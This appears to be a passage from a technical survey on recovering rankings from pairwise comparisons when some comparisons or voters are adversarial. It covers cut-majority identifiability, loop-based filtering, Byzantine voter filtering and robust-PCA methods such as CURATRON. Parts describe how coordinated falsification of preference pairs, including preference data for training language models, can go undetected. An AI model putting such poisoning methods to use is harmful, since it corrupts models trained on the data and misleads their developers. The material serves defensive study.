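The reported chances fit the weights (14, 28, 8, 8, 12)/70 exactly, so there is no inconsistency left for a robust method to detect. Item 2 is now first, item 1 has risen from last to second, and item 5 has dropped from first to third.

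This works because the attacker doubled the weights of items 1 and 2 and multiplied the other three by 4/7, which raised the scores of items 1 and 2 by log 3.5 ≈ 1.25 relative to the rest. Win probabilities within each group depend only on score differences inside that group, which the attack leaves unchanged, so the four untouched pairs fit the false weights as well as the true ones.

The attacker changed three of the seven pairs, but two would have been enough. If the attacker had left the pair 2 and 4 at its true value, the false weights would still fit six of the seven pairs, while the true weights would fit only five. Someone looking for the weights that imply the fewest false pairs would therefore choose the false weights.

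### The cut-majority theorem

The general rule depends on the comparison graph, in which each item is a node and each compared pair is an edge. A cut is any division of the items into two groups, and the edges that cross it are the pairs with one item in each group. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons of each pair, the true weights are identifiable (the data are compatible with only one answer) exactly when every cut has more clean edges than corrupted ones crossing it.

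The condition is necessary because, if at least half of the edges across some cut are false, an attacker can shift one group's weights relative to the other's and make all the false edges agree on that shift. The clean edges across the cut then support one set of weights and the false edges support another, with no way to tell from the data which set is correct.

The condition is also sufficient. Suppose two different sets of weights each fitted a majority of the edges across every cut. Put two items in the same class if the ratio of their weights is the same in both sets. Since the sets differ, there are at least two classes. The sets disagree about the ratio between items in different classes, so an edge between classes can fit at most one of them. Consider the cut that separates one class from all other items. Every edge across it runs between classes, so the two sets would have to fit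 non-overlapping majorities of the same edges, which is impossible.

This condition is necessary only in the worst case. Even when there are more errors than clean edges, a method may still be able to tell them apart if the errors don't agree with each other, since no single set of false weights fits all the errors.

With few items, the rule allows little corruption. When three responses are compared in all three pairs, even one false pair is too many, because every cut has two edges and one false edge makes a tie. The results will look inconsistent, but nobody can tell which of the three pairs is false. With four responses and all six pairs, one false pair is tolerable but two are not. For the fifteen responses in the CURATRON example, where annotators compare all 105 pairs, the weights stay identifiable if at most three of each response's 14 pairs are false. If up to four can be false,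 a coordinated attacker can produce a tie between a group of seven responses and the other eight.

### Why the threshold is one quarter

Checking every cut is impractical because even fifty items have more than 500 trillion cuts. Agarwal and colleagues therefore studied random comparison graphs (Erdős–Rényi graphs), in which each pair has the same chance p of being compared, independently of the others. Each of the n items then has about np edges. If np is at least a large enough multiple of log n, the number of edges across every cut is close to its average, and the condition on cuts reduces to a condition on single items. The weights are identifiable with high probability if fewer than a quarter of the edges at each item are corrupted, but an attacker who can corrupt more than a quarter can choose corruptions that make the weights unidentifiable.

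The threshold is a quarter because, in any group containing at most half of the items, at least about half of each member's edges lead out of the group. Corrupting a quarter of each member's edges therefore reaches at most about half of the edges leading out. An attacker who can corrupt slightly more than a quarter can split the items into two random halves and falsify just over half of each item's edges to the other side. If each item has 40 edges, about 20 of them cross the split, and falsifying 11 of those takes 27.5% of the item's edges.

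This also gives a quick way to check proposed weights, though not to find them. Below the threshold, only the true weights fit more than three quarters of the edges at every item. An ordinary majority isn't enough, because false weights can fit almost three quarters.

### Finding false pairs with loops

To find the weights, Agarwal and colleagues use the consistency requirement from the Bradley–Terry model. The ratio P_ij/P_ji equals v_i/v_j. Going round any closed loop of compared pairs and multiplying these ratios, every weight appears once on top and once below, so the product must be 1. (In terms of logits, they must add up to zero.)

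Suppose the attacker in the five-item example had changed only the pair 1 and 3. The loop from 1 to 3 to 4 and back to 1 would give 7/4 × 1 × 2 = 3.5 instead of 1, so at least one of its three pairs would have to be false. When the attacker changes all three linking pairs, the same loop gives 7/4 × 1 × 4/7 = 1 and passes. Any loop that leaves the group {1, 2} must also return to it, which cancels the factor of 3.5.

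A failed loop doesn't show which of its pairs is to blame. The algorithm resolves this by considering many loops together:

1. It finds all the inconsistent loops up to a maximum length of 4 + log n/log(np), allowing some slack for chance variation in the win shares.
2. It gives each pair a suspicion value between 0 and 1. The values on each inconsistent loop must add up to at least 1, and the values at each item must add up to no more than a small fraction of that item's number of pairs. Among the solutions that satisfy this, it looks for the one with the smallest total. This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently.
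3. It deletes every pair whose value reaches log(np)/(5 log n).
4. It computes the weights from the remaining pairs with a variant of Rank Centrality.

Short loops are enough because random graphs have many short routes between any two items. If the comparison between two items is badly wrong, some short route of clean comparisons also connects them, and the wrong comparison and that route form an inconsistent loop.

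The proof covers much less corruption than the quarter at which the weights stop being identifiable. It allows at most a fraction log(np)/(125 log n) of each item's pairs to be corrupted. Since np can't exceed n, this is never more than 1/125, or 0.8%, so an item needs at least 125 compared pairs before the guarantee tolerates one corrupted pair. Within this limit, the error shrinks with the number of comparisons per pair at the same rate as without an attacker. Agarwal and colleagues left open whether an efficient algorithm can tolerate more corruption on sparse graphs.

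In simulations, the loop-based algorithm withstood far more corruption than its proof guarantees. The simulations ranked 50 items with about eight compared pairs each, a setting where the proof covers corruption rates only up to 0.4%, too low to allow even one false pair. The attacker split the items into random halves and tried to push one half down to 2% of the total weight. The corruption rate ran from 5% to 25% in steps of 2.5 points, with 50 trials at each. The loop-based algorithm's error stayed flat until corruption was heavy enough for some false pairs to get through the filter, while the errors of maximum likelihood and the Rank Centrality variant rose steadily from the start. The pattern was similar on real rankings of 16 kinds of sushi and on a second dataset with 12 items, where the "true" weights were estimated from the clean data by an ordinary method.

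These results against the most damaging kind of attack are encouraging, but they relied on a lot of data. In the simulations with sampled comparisons, each pair was compared about 1,600 times, for a total of roughly 300,000 comparisons to rank 50 items. With ten comparisons per pair, a win share can easily be off by 15 percentage points through chance alone, and a false result of that size would be hard to distinguish from a genuine one.

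The theorem also applies to robust PCA, the method CURATRON uses (see "How does low-rank structure help to repair corrupted comparisons?"), because an attack that falsifies a whole cut leaves a perfectly regular matrix. In their main simulation, Nguyen and colleagues placed the corruption at random, so they did not test the method against coordinated attacks of this kind.

### Why hostile voters defeat Rank Centrality

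Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022), in *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, studied the second case. Some voters are honest and answer according to the Bradley–Terry model. The others are "Byzantine", a computing term for participants who may do anything, including coordinate, and here they aim to spoil the ranking. (The section "What does a single ranking mean when people want different things?" covers people who misreport because they want their own preferences to win.) Asking a voter the same question twice doesn't help, because everyone repeats their first answer.

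Hostile voters can mislead Rank Centrality simply by always choosing the worse item. If honest voters prefer one item 62% of the time and 30% of all voters are hostile, that item wins only 0.7 × 62% ≈ 43% of the comparisons, and the pair appears reversed. At this level of hostility, the same happens to every pair on which honest voters split more evenly than about 71 to 29. Adding voters from the same population makes the estimates of these shares more precise but does not correct the distortion.

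Datar and colleagues proved that, for some sets of true weights, the error this causes never shrinks to zero as long as the hostile share stays constant. The minimum error they proved is small. It is at most about 0.4% of the hostile share, so 30% hostile voters guarantee a relative error of just over 0.1%. The evidence that the damage is serious comes from their simulations, which ranked 200 items with weights between 1 and 100, using about 10,500 pairs and 100 votes per pair. When about 30% of the voters always chose the worse item, the correlation between Rank Centrality's ranking and the true one (Kendall's tau, which is 1 minus twice the ranking distance) fell to nearly 0, the value expected from a random ranking. This fits the calculation above, since around 60% of pairs in such a set have weights close enough for the hostile voters to reverse them.

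### Filtering out hostile voters

The Byzantine Spectral Ranking algorithm removes suspicious voters before running Rank Centrality. It works on one item at a time. A random panel of k voters compares the item with all of its opponents, scoring +1 for each win and −1 for each loss. The algorithm adds up each voter's scores, finds the median total, and flags voters whose totals are far from it. As long as honest voters are in the majority, hostile voters can't move the median far.

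Simple totals would miss a careful liar. Suppose an item has two weak opponents and two strong ones, and each win counts as +1 and each loss as −1. A typical honest voter says the item beats the weak pair and loses to the strong pair, for a total of 0. Someone who reverses all four answers also gets 0. But if the algorithm flips the signs for the strong opponents before adding, the honest voter gets 4 and the liar gets −4. Nobody knows in advance which combination will expose the liars, so the algorithm tries every pattern of signs. If unusually many voters stand out under some pattern, it removes them from that item's panel. It leaves a handful of outliers alone because some honest voters will stand out by chance and a few hostile ones can't do much harm.

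The filter can leave in hostile voters whose answers look normal, but after filtering their answers have limited effect on the ranking. It doesn't try to identify bad people, which Datar and colleagues argue is an advantage because someone who lies about one item may give useful answers about others.

No algorithm can reliably recover the honest voters' weights once half of the voters are hostile. Suppose half of the voters answer according to one set of weights and half according to another. The votes are the same whichever half is honest, so no method can be right more than half the time in both cases. Am-ELO's reversed rankings pose the same problem, and the solution is again to assume something about the group, in this case that honest people outnumber hostile ones.

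The guarantee depends on random panels as much as on an honest majority, because random assignment spreads hostile voters thinly over all pairs. If voters could choose which pairs to judge, a small hostile minority could outnumber the honest voters on a few pairs, and the guarantee for any hostile share below one half would no longer apply. Public leaderboards can face this kind of concentrated voting (see "How stable are public model rankings built from votes?").

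### What the guarantee costs

If the hostile share is at most (1 − ε)/2, the theorem for the basic algorithm requires

k ≥ 18 d / ε²

comparisons per pair, where d is the largest number of opponents that any item has. With 100 opponents and 10% hostile voters, ε is 0.8 and each pair needs about 2,800 comparisons. With 40% hostile voters, ε is 0.2 and the number rises to 45,000. The method can therefore approach the limit of one half, but at rapidly increasing cost.

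Computing time is a second obstacle. An item with 20 opponents has about a million sign patterns, and one with 100 has about 10³⁰. A faster version divides the opponents into small batches and tests each batch separately. For 200 items, a batch has about eight opponents and 256 patterns. This makes the running time proportional to n², and the required number of comparisons then grows with log n instead of d.

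The theorem's accuracy guarantee is weak for any realistic number of items. For the fast version, the bound on the relative error is at least 480 × √(log log n / log n), multiplied by a further factor for the spread of the weights. At 200 items, the bound is about 270 before that factor is included, while ignoring all the votes and giving every item the same weight would produce an error below 1. With the thresholds from the proof, the filter also can't flag anyone when there are fewer than about 10²¹ items, so the algorithm is then identical to Rank Centrality.

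For the simulations, Datar and colleagues therefore replaced the thresholds with stricter ones that the theorem doesn't cover. They tried four kinds of sabotage and averaged ten trials. The new filter did worst when all hostile voters followed the same random ranking. Even then, the fast algorithm's error was about half that of Rank Centrality at every share of hostile voters they tested. When they increased the number of items and the votes per pair together, the fast algorithm's error slowly fell, while Rank Centrality's did not.

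The filter was also tested on real rankings of ten kinds of sushi from 5,000 people, with some replaced by hostile rankings. It improved the results in most cases but improved the order itself only slightly, partly because five of the ten kinds were almost equally popular. The test had to use complete rankings because few datasets have one identified person compare the same item with many others.

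The one-half result establishes how much an attacker must control to make recovery impossible in principle, but it doesn't show that a dataset with 30% hostile annotators and ten judgements per pair is safe.

### When the adversary only chooses the pairs

Honest answers can also lead to ranking errors if someone influences which pairs people compare. In the semi-random adversary model, every pair has at least probability p of being compared, and the adversary can raise that probability for any pairs but can't change the answers. The adversary need not be an attacker. *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries* (Lee, Makur and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a project that starts with one set of items and adds more later, so that the older items have far more comparisons with each other.

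Extra honest data can make Rank Centrality less accurate. The walker considers each opponent with probability 1/d, where d is the number of opponents of the most-compared item. If one item has hundreds of opponents, a walker on an item with only five will hardly ever move. The walk then takes much longer to settle, and small errors in the win shares affect the result more. Lee and colleagues proved that, under some conditions on how uneven the comparisons are, Rank Centrality keeps its usual accuracy as long as the walk still settles quickly. For instance, this holds when the items fall into a fixed number of groups, comparisons within groups are more likely than comparisons between them by at most a constant factor, and the graph is dense enough.

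When the walk becomes too slow, giving less weight to over-represented pairs can speed it up again. Lee and colleagues simulated 30 to 135 items split into three equal groups. They compared every pair within the first group and every pair between the first and second groups, but none between the first and third. Each remaining pair had only a small chance of being compared. Reweighting lowered the error, and the advantage grew with the number of items. Reweighting made little difference when every pair was equally likely to be compared.

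Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Top-K ranking with a monotone adversary*, had earlier used such weights with maximum likelihood. They proved that this weighted method finds the exact set of the best K items with an amount of data within a factor of log² n of the smallest possible. It computes the weights from the comparison graph, without using the comparison results.

A newer result suggests that maximum likelihood doesn't need the weights. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, proved that ordinary maximum likelihood recovers all the score differences as the number of items, n, grows, however unevenly the comparisons are spread. The proof requires that the true scores stay within a fixed range and that n times the smallest chance of any pair being compared grows faster than (log n)². If annotators are honest but comparisons are lopsided,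 a developer may therefore find it simpler to replace Rank Centrality with maximum likelihood than to reweight.

### Few links between groups

All these results become much weaker when the comparison graph consists of dense groups with few links between them. Suppose there are two groups of 50 models. People have compared all 2,450 pairs within the groups but only five pairs across them, with no model in more than one of the five. An attacker who falsifies three of those five can decide which group ranks higher. That is 0.12% of all the compared pairs and at most one in 50 of any model's comparisons. Both shares are far below one quarter, but the one-quarter threshold doesn't protect this dataset because its graph isn't random.

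Rankings can be unreliable even when the data are honest, if few comparisons link one group of items to another. Han and colleagues treat the comparison graph as an electrical network in which each comparison is a wire. The error in the score difference between two items depends partly on the resistance between them, which is high if few routes connect them. If m comparisons link two groups, the standard error of the difference between the groups is at least about 2/√m. With ten linking comparisons this minimum is 0.63, so a true difference of half a point could easily appear with the wrong sign. Millions of further comparisons inside the groups wouldn't reduce this minimum.

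The weakest point of a graph is its smallest cut, which standard algorithms find quickly. An attacker who can choose any pairs needs to falsify half the pairs that cross that cut. If the attacker falsifies fewer, the weights can still be identified. Agarwal and colleagues found that two real datasets often used in ranking research, GIF and YouTube, have cuts where one false pair is enough, so at most two pairs cross them. They couldn't use either dataset to test their algorithm.

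Preference data for training language models are usually more vulnerable, because annotators compare responses to the same prompt. No comparisons link responses to different prompts, so each prompt has a separate graph. If a prompt has only two responses, its graph has a single edge, and no other comparison can contradict a false result. When one person ranks all the responses to a prompt, as InstructGPT's contractors did, the graph has more edges, but a dishonest ranking is as internally consistent as an honest one. A reward model connects the prompts, but any protection this provides comes from assumptions about its scoring function, not from these theorems.

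Developers who rank whole models can fix a weak graph by scheduling more comparisons between the groups. This is harder for responses, because it makes little sense to ask whether a poem is better than an answer to a tax question.

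## How does low-rank structure help to repair corrupted comparisons?

Nguyen and colleagues exploit the redundancy in Bradley–Terry data in a different way from loop checking. They put the logits of all the pairwise probabilities into one table, the logit matrix. If honest comparisons follow the model, a few entries of this matrix determine all the others. An algorithm can then fill in missing entries and, within limits, correct false ones.

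### An example with four responses

Suppose responses A, B, C and D have scores of 2.5, 1.5, 1 and 0. Each entry of the logit matrix is the row's score minus the column's score:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| C | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| D | −2.5 | −1.5 | −1 | 0 |

Adding 1 to every entry of row B gives row A. Subtracting 0.5 gives row C, and subtracting 1.5 gives row D. Every row is therefore row B plus a multiple of the row (1, 1, 1, 1). These two rows are enough to build the whole table, so its matrix rank is 2.

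The same holds for any number of responses. If w is the column of scores and 1 is a column of ones, then

logit matrix = w1ᵀ − 1wᵀ

The first product has w_i everywhere in row i, and the second has w_j everywhere in column j. Each has a matrix rank of 1, so their difference has a matrix rank of at most 2, and of 0 if all the scores are equal. *Rank Aggregation via Nuclear Norm Minimization* (2011) used this form to turn ranking into the problem of recovering a low-rank matrix from some of its entries.

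If we delete the entry for A against B, we can recover it from the comparisons with C. A is 1.5 above C and B is 0.5 above C, so A is 1 above B. The comparisons with D give the same result, since 2.5 − 1.5 = 1.

Suppose instead that someone changes this entry from 1 to −2, so that A appears to beat B only 12% of the time. Both indirect routes still give 1, so they agree with each other but not with the direct result. The loops A–B–C and A–B–D no longer add up to zero, while A–C–D and B–C–D still do. If only one pair is false, it must be A–B, because that is the only pair the two inconsistent loops share. The change also raises the matrix rank from 2 to 4.

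This repair used the full Bradley–Terry model. A method that uses only the fact that the matrix rank should be 2 can detect an error, but with four responses it can't identify which entry to change. It could leave the false −2 for A against B in place and change C against D from 1 to −0.5. That also restores the matrix rank to 2, and the resulting comparisons contain no cycles and rank the responses B, A, D, C. A fifth response would identify the wrong entry if C, D and the new response all had different scores, because correcting A against B would then be the only single change that restores the matrix rank.

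### A wider class of preferences

The logit matrix can have low matrix rank even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. Rajkumar and Agarwal (2016), in *When can we rank well from comparisons…?*, defined a class of preference matrices by this property alone. A matrix belongs to the class if applying some fixed increasing function, such as the logit, to every entry gives a matrix of rank at most r. The class also includes the Thurstone model, an older model similar to Bradley–Terry but based on the normal distribution, when the function is that distribution's counterpart to the logit.

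With a matrix rank of 2, no ties and no cycles, the class has a simple description. Each item has a score s_i and a positive weight u_i, and

logit(P_ij) = u_i u_j (s_i − s_j)

This follows from a factorization that Nguyen and colleagues take from Rajkumar and Agarwal. Setting every item's weight to 1 gives the Bradley–Terry model. An item with a larger weight wins and loses by wider margins against every other item.

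Low matrix rank does not rule out cycles. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, the 3 × 3 logit matrix still has a matrix rank of 2, as does every logit matrix for three items that aren't all tied. Rajkumar and Agarwal's guarantee therefore also requires stochastic transitivity, as Agarwal explains in *On Ranking and Choice Models*. This condition means that if i beats j more than half the time and j beats k more than half the time, then i must beat k more than half the time. The section "Are human preferences low-rank?" discusses whether real preferences meet these conditions.

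### Filling in missing pairs

Matrix completion fills in the missing entries of a low-rank matrix. This is possible because such a matrix has far fewer independent numbers than entries. For example, 100 responses form 4,950 pairs, but 197 numbers determine a rank-2 logit matrix, and 99 are enough under the Bradley–Terry model.

Rajkumar and Agarwal proved that, without corruption, about n log n randomly chosen pairs are enough to learn a good ranking of n items. For 1,000 items, that is about 6,900 of the 499,500 possible pairs. The theorem allows for an additional constant factor, so it gives the growth rate of the requirement, not the number of pairs a project needs. The logarithm is there because the pairs are chosen at random. With fewer than about half of n log n pairs, some items will probably not appear in any comparison, and no method can rank them.

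People also have to repeat each comparison, because a single win or loss gives little information about a probability. In a doctoral thesis, Rajkumar (2018) gives the number of repetitions per pair as on the order of log n. For a matrix of rank r, *Inductive Pairwise Ranking* (Niranjan and Rajkumar, 2017) gives about r n log n pairs, each compared about r log n times. *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) gives r n log n as the number of comparisons, without counting repetitions.

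The low-rank pairwise ranking algorithm takes the logits of the observed win shares, completes the matrix and ranks the items from the result. Nguyen and colleagues call it CORATRON and use it for data with missing pairs but no corruption.

### Robust PCA

In matrix completion, we know which entries are missing, whereas a corrupted matrix has every entry but some are wrong, and we don't know which ones or by how much. Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard way to fit a low-rank matrix to data, handles corruption badly because it minimizes squared errors. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009) point out in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?* that one badly corrupted entry can pull the fitted matrix arbitrarily far from the true one.

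Robust PCA assumes that the data matrix M is a sum,

M = L + S

where L has low matrix rank and S, the corruption, is zero almost everywhere. The non-zero entries of S can be as large as an attacker likes. Nguyen and colleagues use the algorithm that Netrapalli, Niranjan and colleagues (2014), in *Non-convex Robust PCA*, developed:

1. Move the largest entries of M into S.
2. Find the matrix with a matrix rank of 1 that best fits what remains, M − S. This is the first estimate of L.
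3. Compute M − L and put every entry above a threshold into S. Then fit L again, lower the threshold and repeat.
4. When this stops helping, allow L a matrix rank of 2 and continue in the same way, up to r.

The review *Static and Dynamic Robust PCA and Matrix Completion* (2018) explains why this works for a rank-1 matrix. Once the largest outliers are gone, even a simple fit is roughly right, so smaller errors stand out against it. In the four-response example, no true entry exceeds 2.5, so a false logit of 7 would stand out immediately, but a false −2 would look ordinary until the algorithm estimates that entry to be near 1.

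The method can only work if L doesn't look like corruption and the corruption doesn't look like L. This leads to two conditions.

The corrupted entries must be few in every row and column, not just few overall. Suppose an attacker adds 3 to each of D's logits against A, B and C. The new matrix still fits a set of scores exactly, but D's score is now 3 instead of 0, which moves D from last place to first. The same problem arises whenever an attacker shifts every comparison between one group of responses and the rest by the same amount. With fifteen responses, the attack on D requires changing only 14 of the 105 pairs. All of D's pairs are then false, although each other response has only one false pair.

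The low-rank part must also be spread out over many rows. Suppose A has a score of 2, and B, C and D all have a score of 0. An attacker changes A's logit against B from 2 to −2:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rows B, C and D are multiples of one another, so the matrix still has rank 2 and robust PCA has nothing to correct. The same would be true with a thousand tied responses instead of three, because all the information about A is in a single row and its mirror image in a column.

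Incoherence, written μ, measures this concentration. Take r perpendicular columns of length 1 that together span the columns of L, and place them side by side. Each item then has a row of r numbers. The squared lengths of these rows add up to r, so they average r/n, and μ² is the largest one divided by that average. If all items matter equally, μ is 1. If a single item takes up as much as it can, μ² reaches its maximum of n/r. (Candès and colleagues use μ for what is μ² here.)

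For a Bradley–Terry matrix, one of the two columns is constant and the other is proportional to each score's distance from the mean. This gives

μ² = (1 + z²)/2

where z is the number of standard deviations between the mean score and the score furthest from it. The first example, with scores from 0 to 2.5, has a μ² of 1.46. The one with a single standout has a μ² of 2, the maximum for four items. A response that is far better or far worse than all the others therefore makes recovery harder.

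This weakness comes from robust PCA, not the data. The altered table is inconsistent with the Bradley–Terry model, since B can't tie with C if B is 2 points above A and A is 2 points above C. The cut-majority theorem places no condition on the scores, but robust PCA needs one because it searches among all low-rank matrices and ignores the fact that one of the two columns must be constant. *One-Bit Matrix Completion for Pairwise Comparison Matrices* (2013) similarly objects that applying generic matrix completion to rankings wastes known structure, such as the fact that each entry is the negative of its mirror image.

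Netrapalli and colleagues proved that their algorithm recovers L to any desired accuracy if corruption affects at most a fraction 1/(512μ²r) of the entries in each row and column. Within that limit, the corrupted entries can be anywhere and have any size. They call the limit tight up to constants, meaning that beyond some fixed multiple of it, no method can split some matrices correctly. Because of the factor of 512, the limit is only 1/1024 of each row when r = 2 and μ = 1, whereas Bradley–Terry scores stay identifiable until about a quarter of each item's pairs are false.

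Candès and colleagues proved that a different algorithm tolerates some constant fraction of corrupted entries, even when the matrix rank is fairly high. Their proof assumes that the corrupted positions are random, which is reasonable for faulty sensors but not for an attacker who chooses what to falsify.

### RORATRON, line by line

RORATRON, Nguyen and colleagues' algorithm for complete but corrupted data, takes K comparisons of every pair and the matrix rank r as input. The user must supply r, which is 2 for the Bradley–Terry model.

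1. For each pair, compute the share of the K comparisons that the first response won. Put 1/2 on the diagonal, where a response would meet itself.
2. Fill in the other half of the table, so that each entry and its mirror image add up to 1.
3. Take the logit of every entry and apply robust PCA. This returns a repaired logit matrix and a matrix of suspected corruption.
4. Turn the repaired logits back into probabilities and sort the responses by Copeland score.
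5. Return the ranking.

Line 4 uses only the direction of each repaired preference, so an error in line 3 matters only if it pushes a probability across 1/2. The pairs at risk are those with probabilities near 1/2.

In line 3, the logit is infinite if a response wins all K comparisons against another. This can easily happen by chance when K is small, and an attacker can make it happen at any K. The algorithm has no rule for this case, so users have to add one, for example by capping win shares at 99%.

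Nguyen and colleagues also suggest checking the matrix rank before any repair. They take a rank near 2 to indicate clean data and a higher rank to suggest noise or tampering. In real comparisons, chance variation in the win shares raises the rank even when everyone is honest, so the check has to test whether the extra components are larger than chance would produce. The check also completely misses the attack on all of D's pairs.

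### What Theorem 1 promises

Theorem 1 states that, with a probability of at least 1 − 1/n³, RORATRON's ranking is within a distance ε of the true preferences. It requires the following:

- The true logit matrix has a matrix rank of at most r and an incoherence of μ.
- Annotators compare every pair K times, and all the comparisons are independent.
- The adversary adds a number to some of the win shares and subtracts it from their mirror images. At most d entries in any row or column change, where d < n/(512μ²r). The adversary may choose the positions, directions and sizes of the changes freely.
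- The logit has a steepness of at most L for probabilities between P_min/2 and 1 − P_min/2, where P_min is the smallest true preference probability. (L is a number here, not the matrix from robust PCA.) The more one-sided the most lopsided pair is, the larger L becomes.
- K is large enough.

"Large enough" has two versions, which depend on the sampling noise, the difference between the logits of the honest win shares and the true logits. The first is

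K ≥ 16384 μ⁴ (1 + γ) L² log²n (10 log n + 2 log 2) / (ε Δ²)

Here Δ is the absolute logit of the most evenly matched pair. The number γ describes the sorting step: the ranking it produces may disagree with the matrix on at most γ times as many pairs as the best possible ranking would. For Copeland scores, γ is 5. This version applies only if the noise matrix's spectral norm, a measure of its overall strength, is at most 2 log n times its largest entry. With independent noise, that eventually fails as n grows, because the ratio increases roughly with the square root of n. The second version is

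K ≥ 8192 μ⁴ (1 + γ) L² n² (5 log n + log 2) / (ε Δ²)

This version requires the spectral norm to be at most n times the largest entry, which is true of every n × n matrix, but it has a factor of n² in place of log²n. In both versions, halving the gap between the two closest responses quadruples the number of comparisons needed for every pair.

The theorem as stated omits a condition it needs, stochastic transitivity. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time, and nobody corrupts the comparisons. The logit matrix has matrix rank 2, so the theorem implies that a large enough K gives a ranking with as small a distance as one likes. But every ranking of these three responses gets at least one of the three pairs wrong, so the distance can't fall below 1/3. The proof uses the argument from Rajkumar and Agarwal's theorem, which includes the condition. Adding it here rules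 out such cases, and Bradley–Terry preferences always satisfy it.

Theorem 1 covers falsified pairs but not hostile annotators who judge every pair, because they shift nearly all the win shares and so corrupt almost every entry.

Nguyen and colleagues also conclude that the algorithm identifies the corrupted comparisons. Netrapalli and colleagues' theorem partly supports this, because it guarantees that every entry robust PCA flags is corrupted, provided that the sampling noise in each entry is small enough. It doesn't guarantee that every corrupted entry is flagged, and robust PCA can miss small changes when the data are noisy. Each flag also applies to a pair, so it doesn't show which annotator was responsible or which of the K judgements were false.

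### Corollary 1 and the value of μ

Corollary 1 applies Theorem 1 to the Bradley–Terry model. If the true preferences follow that model and each row and column has at most n/(1024μ²) corrupted entries, then RORATRON with r = 2 returns a ranking within ε of the truth, again with probability 1 − 1/n³. The same requirements on K apply. The corollary is the basis for the claim that the algorithm tolerates a number of corrupted comparisons per response proportional to n, and a number of corrupted pairs overall proportional to n². Both rates hold only if μ stays bounded as n grows.

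The corollary takes μ from a formula that Nguyen and colleagues attribute to Rajkumar and Agarwal:

μ = √(n/2) × (1 + (w_max − w̄)²/(w_min − w̄)²)

where w̄ is the mean score and w_max and w_min are the highest and lowest scores. This can't be right under the paper's own definition of incoherence. For r = 2, μ never exceeds √(n/2), and the formula always gives more than that. It appears to contain a factor of √n too many, and taken literally it makes the permitted number of corrupted entries less than one, however many responses there are. The proof of Theorem 1 works for the true incoherence, so a corrected corollary would use (1 + z²)/2 for μ² and allow up to

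n / (512(1 + z²))

corrupted entries per row. The section "How far do the low-rank guarantees and experiments reach?" works out what this means for realistic numbers of responses.

### CURATRON, for missing and corrupted pairs

The algorithm that gives the paper its name handles both problems together. It differs from RORATRON in two places.

1. For each pair that annotators compared, compute the win share. For pairs that nobody compared, enter 1/2, which has a logit of 0.
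2. Fill in the mirror images.
3. Take logits and run OptSpace, a matrix-completion algorithm by Keshavan, Montanari and Oh, on the entries for the compared pairs. It looks for a low-rank matrix that fits those entries and uses it to fill in the rest.
4. Apply robust PCA to the completed matrix.
5. Turn the result back into probabilities and sort by Copeland score.
6. Return the ranking.

Running completion (line 3) before robust PCA (line 4) is a weakness, because completion then works from data that still contain the false entries. In the four-response example, suppose the entry for A against C is missing and the one for A against B is a false −2. The route through B then puts A 1.5 points below C, while the route through D puts A 1.5 points above C. A method that fits all the entries at once will give a value between these two, so the restored entry will be wrong. One false entry can distort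 many restored ones in this way, so the errors are no longer confined to a few places by the time robust PCA runs. Candès and colleagues discuss filling gaps and looking for errors in a single step.

The guarantee for CURATRON is correspondingly weak. Theorem 2 states that the ranking is within ε of the truth with a probability of at least 1 − 2/n³ if

- the true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model;
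- the set of compared pairs is a uniformly random choice among all sets of its size, and it contains at least C″ n log n pairs;
- annotators compare each of these pairs at least c n⁴/Δ_w times, where Δ_w is the smallest difference between any two scores;
- no corrupted win share changes by more than Δ_w log n/(C_Δ n).

C″, c and C_Δ are constants whose values the paper doesn't give.

Theorem 1 lets the adversary change only a few entries, but by any amount. Theorem 2 also limits the size of each change, and the limit is tiny because the proof treats corruption as a small disturbance that matrix completion has to tolerate. For example, if the two closest scores among fifteen responses differ by 0.1, honest annotators prefer the better of those two 52.5% of the time. If C_Δ is 1, the adversary may move a win share by at most 1.8 percentage points, which isn't enough to reverse even this closest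 pair, and a larger C_Δ makes the limit smaller. So unless C_Δ is well below 1, Theorem 2 covers only corruption too weak to change which response wins any of the comparisons that people made.

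## How far do the low-rank guarantees and experiments reach?

Theorem 1 allows no corruption at any of the sizes Nguyen and colleagues tested, and for fifteen responses it requires trillions of comparisons per pair. Their algorithms did much better in experiments than the theorem guarantees. But the experiments on chatbot responses used exact probabilities computed from a language model's ratings, so they involved no human annotators and no chance variation from a limited number of judgements.

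### How much corruption the theorem allows

Even in the best case, with r = 2 and μ = 1, the limit of n/1024 false entries per row means that a prompt needs more than 1,024 responses before the theorem covers a single one. The tests used far fewer responses and far more corruption:

| Test | Responses | False entries per row allowed if μ = 1 | False entries per row in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
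| One prompt, 10% corruption | 15 | 0.015 | about 1.4 |
| Training test with injected responses | up to 39 | 0.038 | about 15 for each injected response |
| Synthetic data | 500 | 0.49 | about 100 |

Realistic scores lower the limit further. Evenly spaced scores have a μ² of about 2, which halves the limit to n/2048. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the most extreme scores move further out as n grows, and covering one false entry takes between 8,000 and 9,000 responses.

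With fifteen evenly spaced scores, the top score is 1.62 standard deviations above the mean, so μ² = (1 + 1.62²)/2 ≈ 1.81. The faulty formula in Corollary 1 gives 30, because it always gives 2n for evenly spaced scores. That value would allow 1/2048 of a false entry per row at any n. Without the extra factor of √n, the formula would give 2, which is close to the true value.

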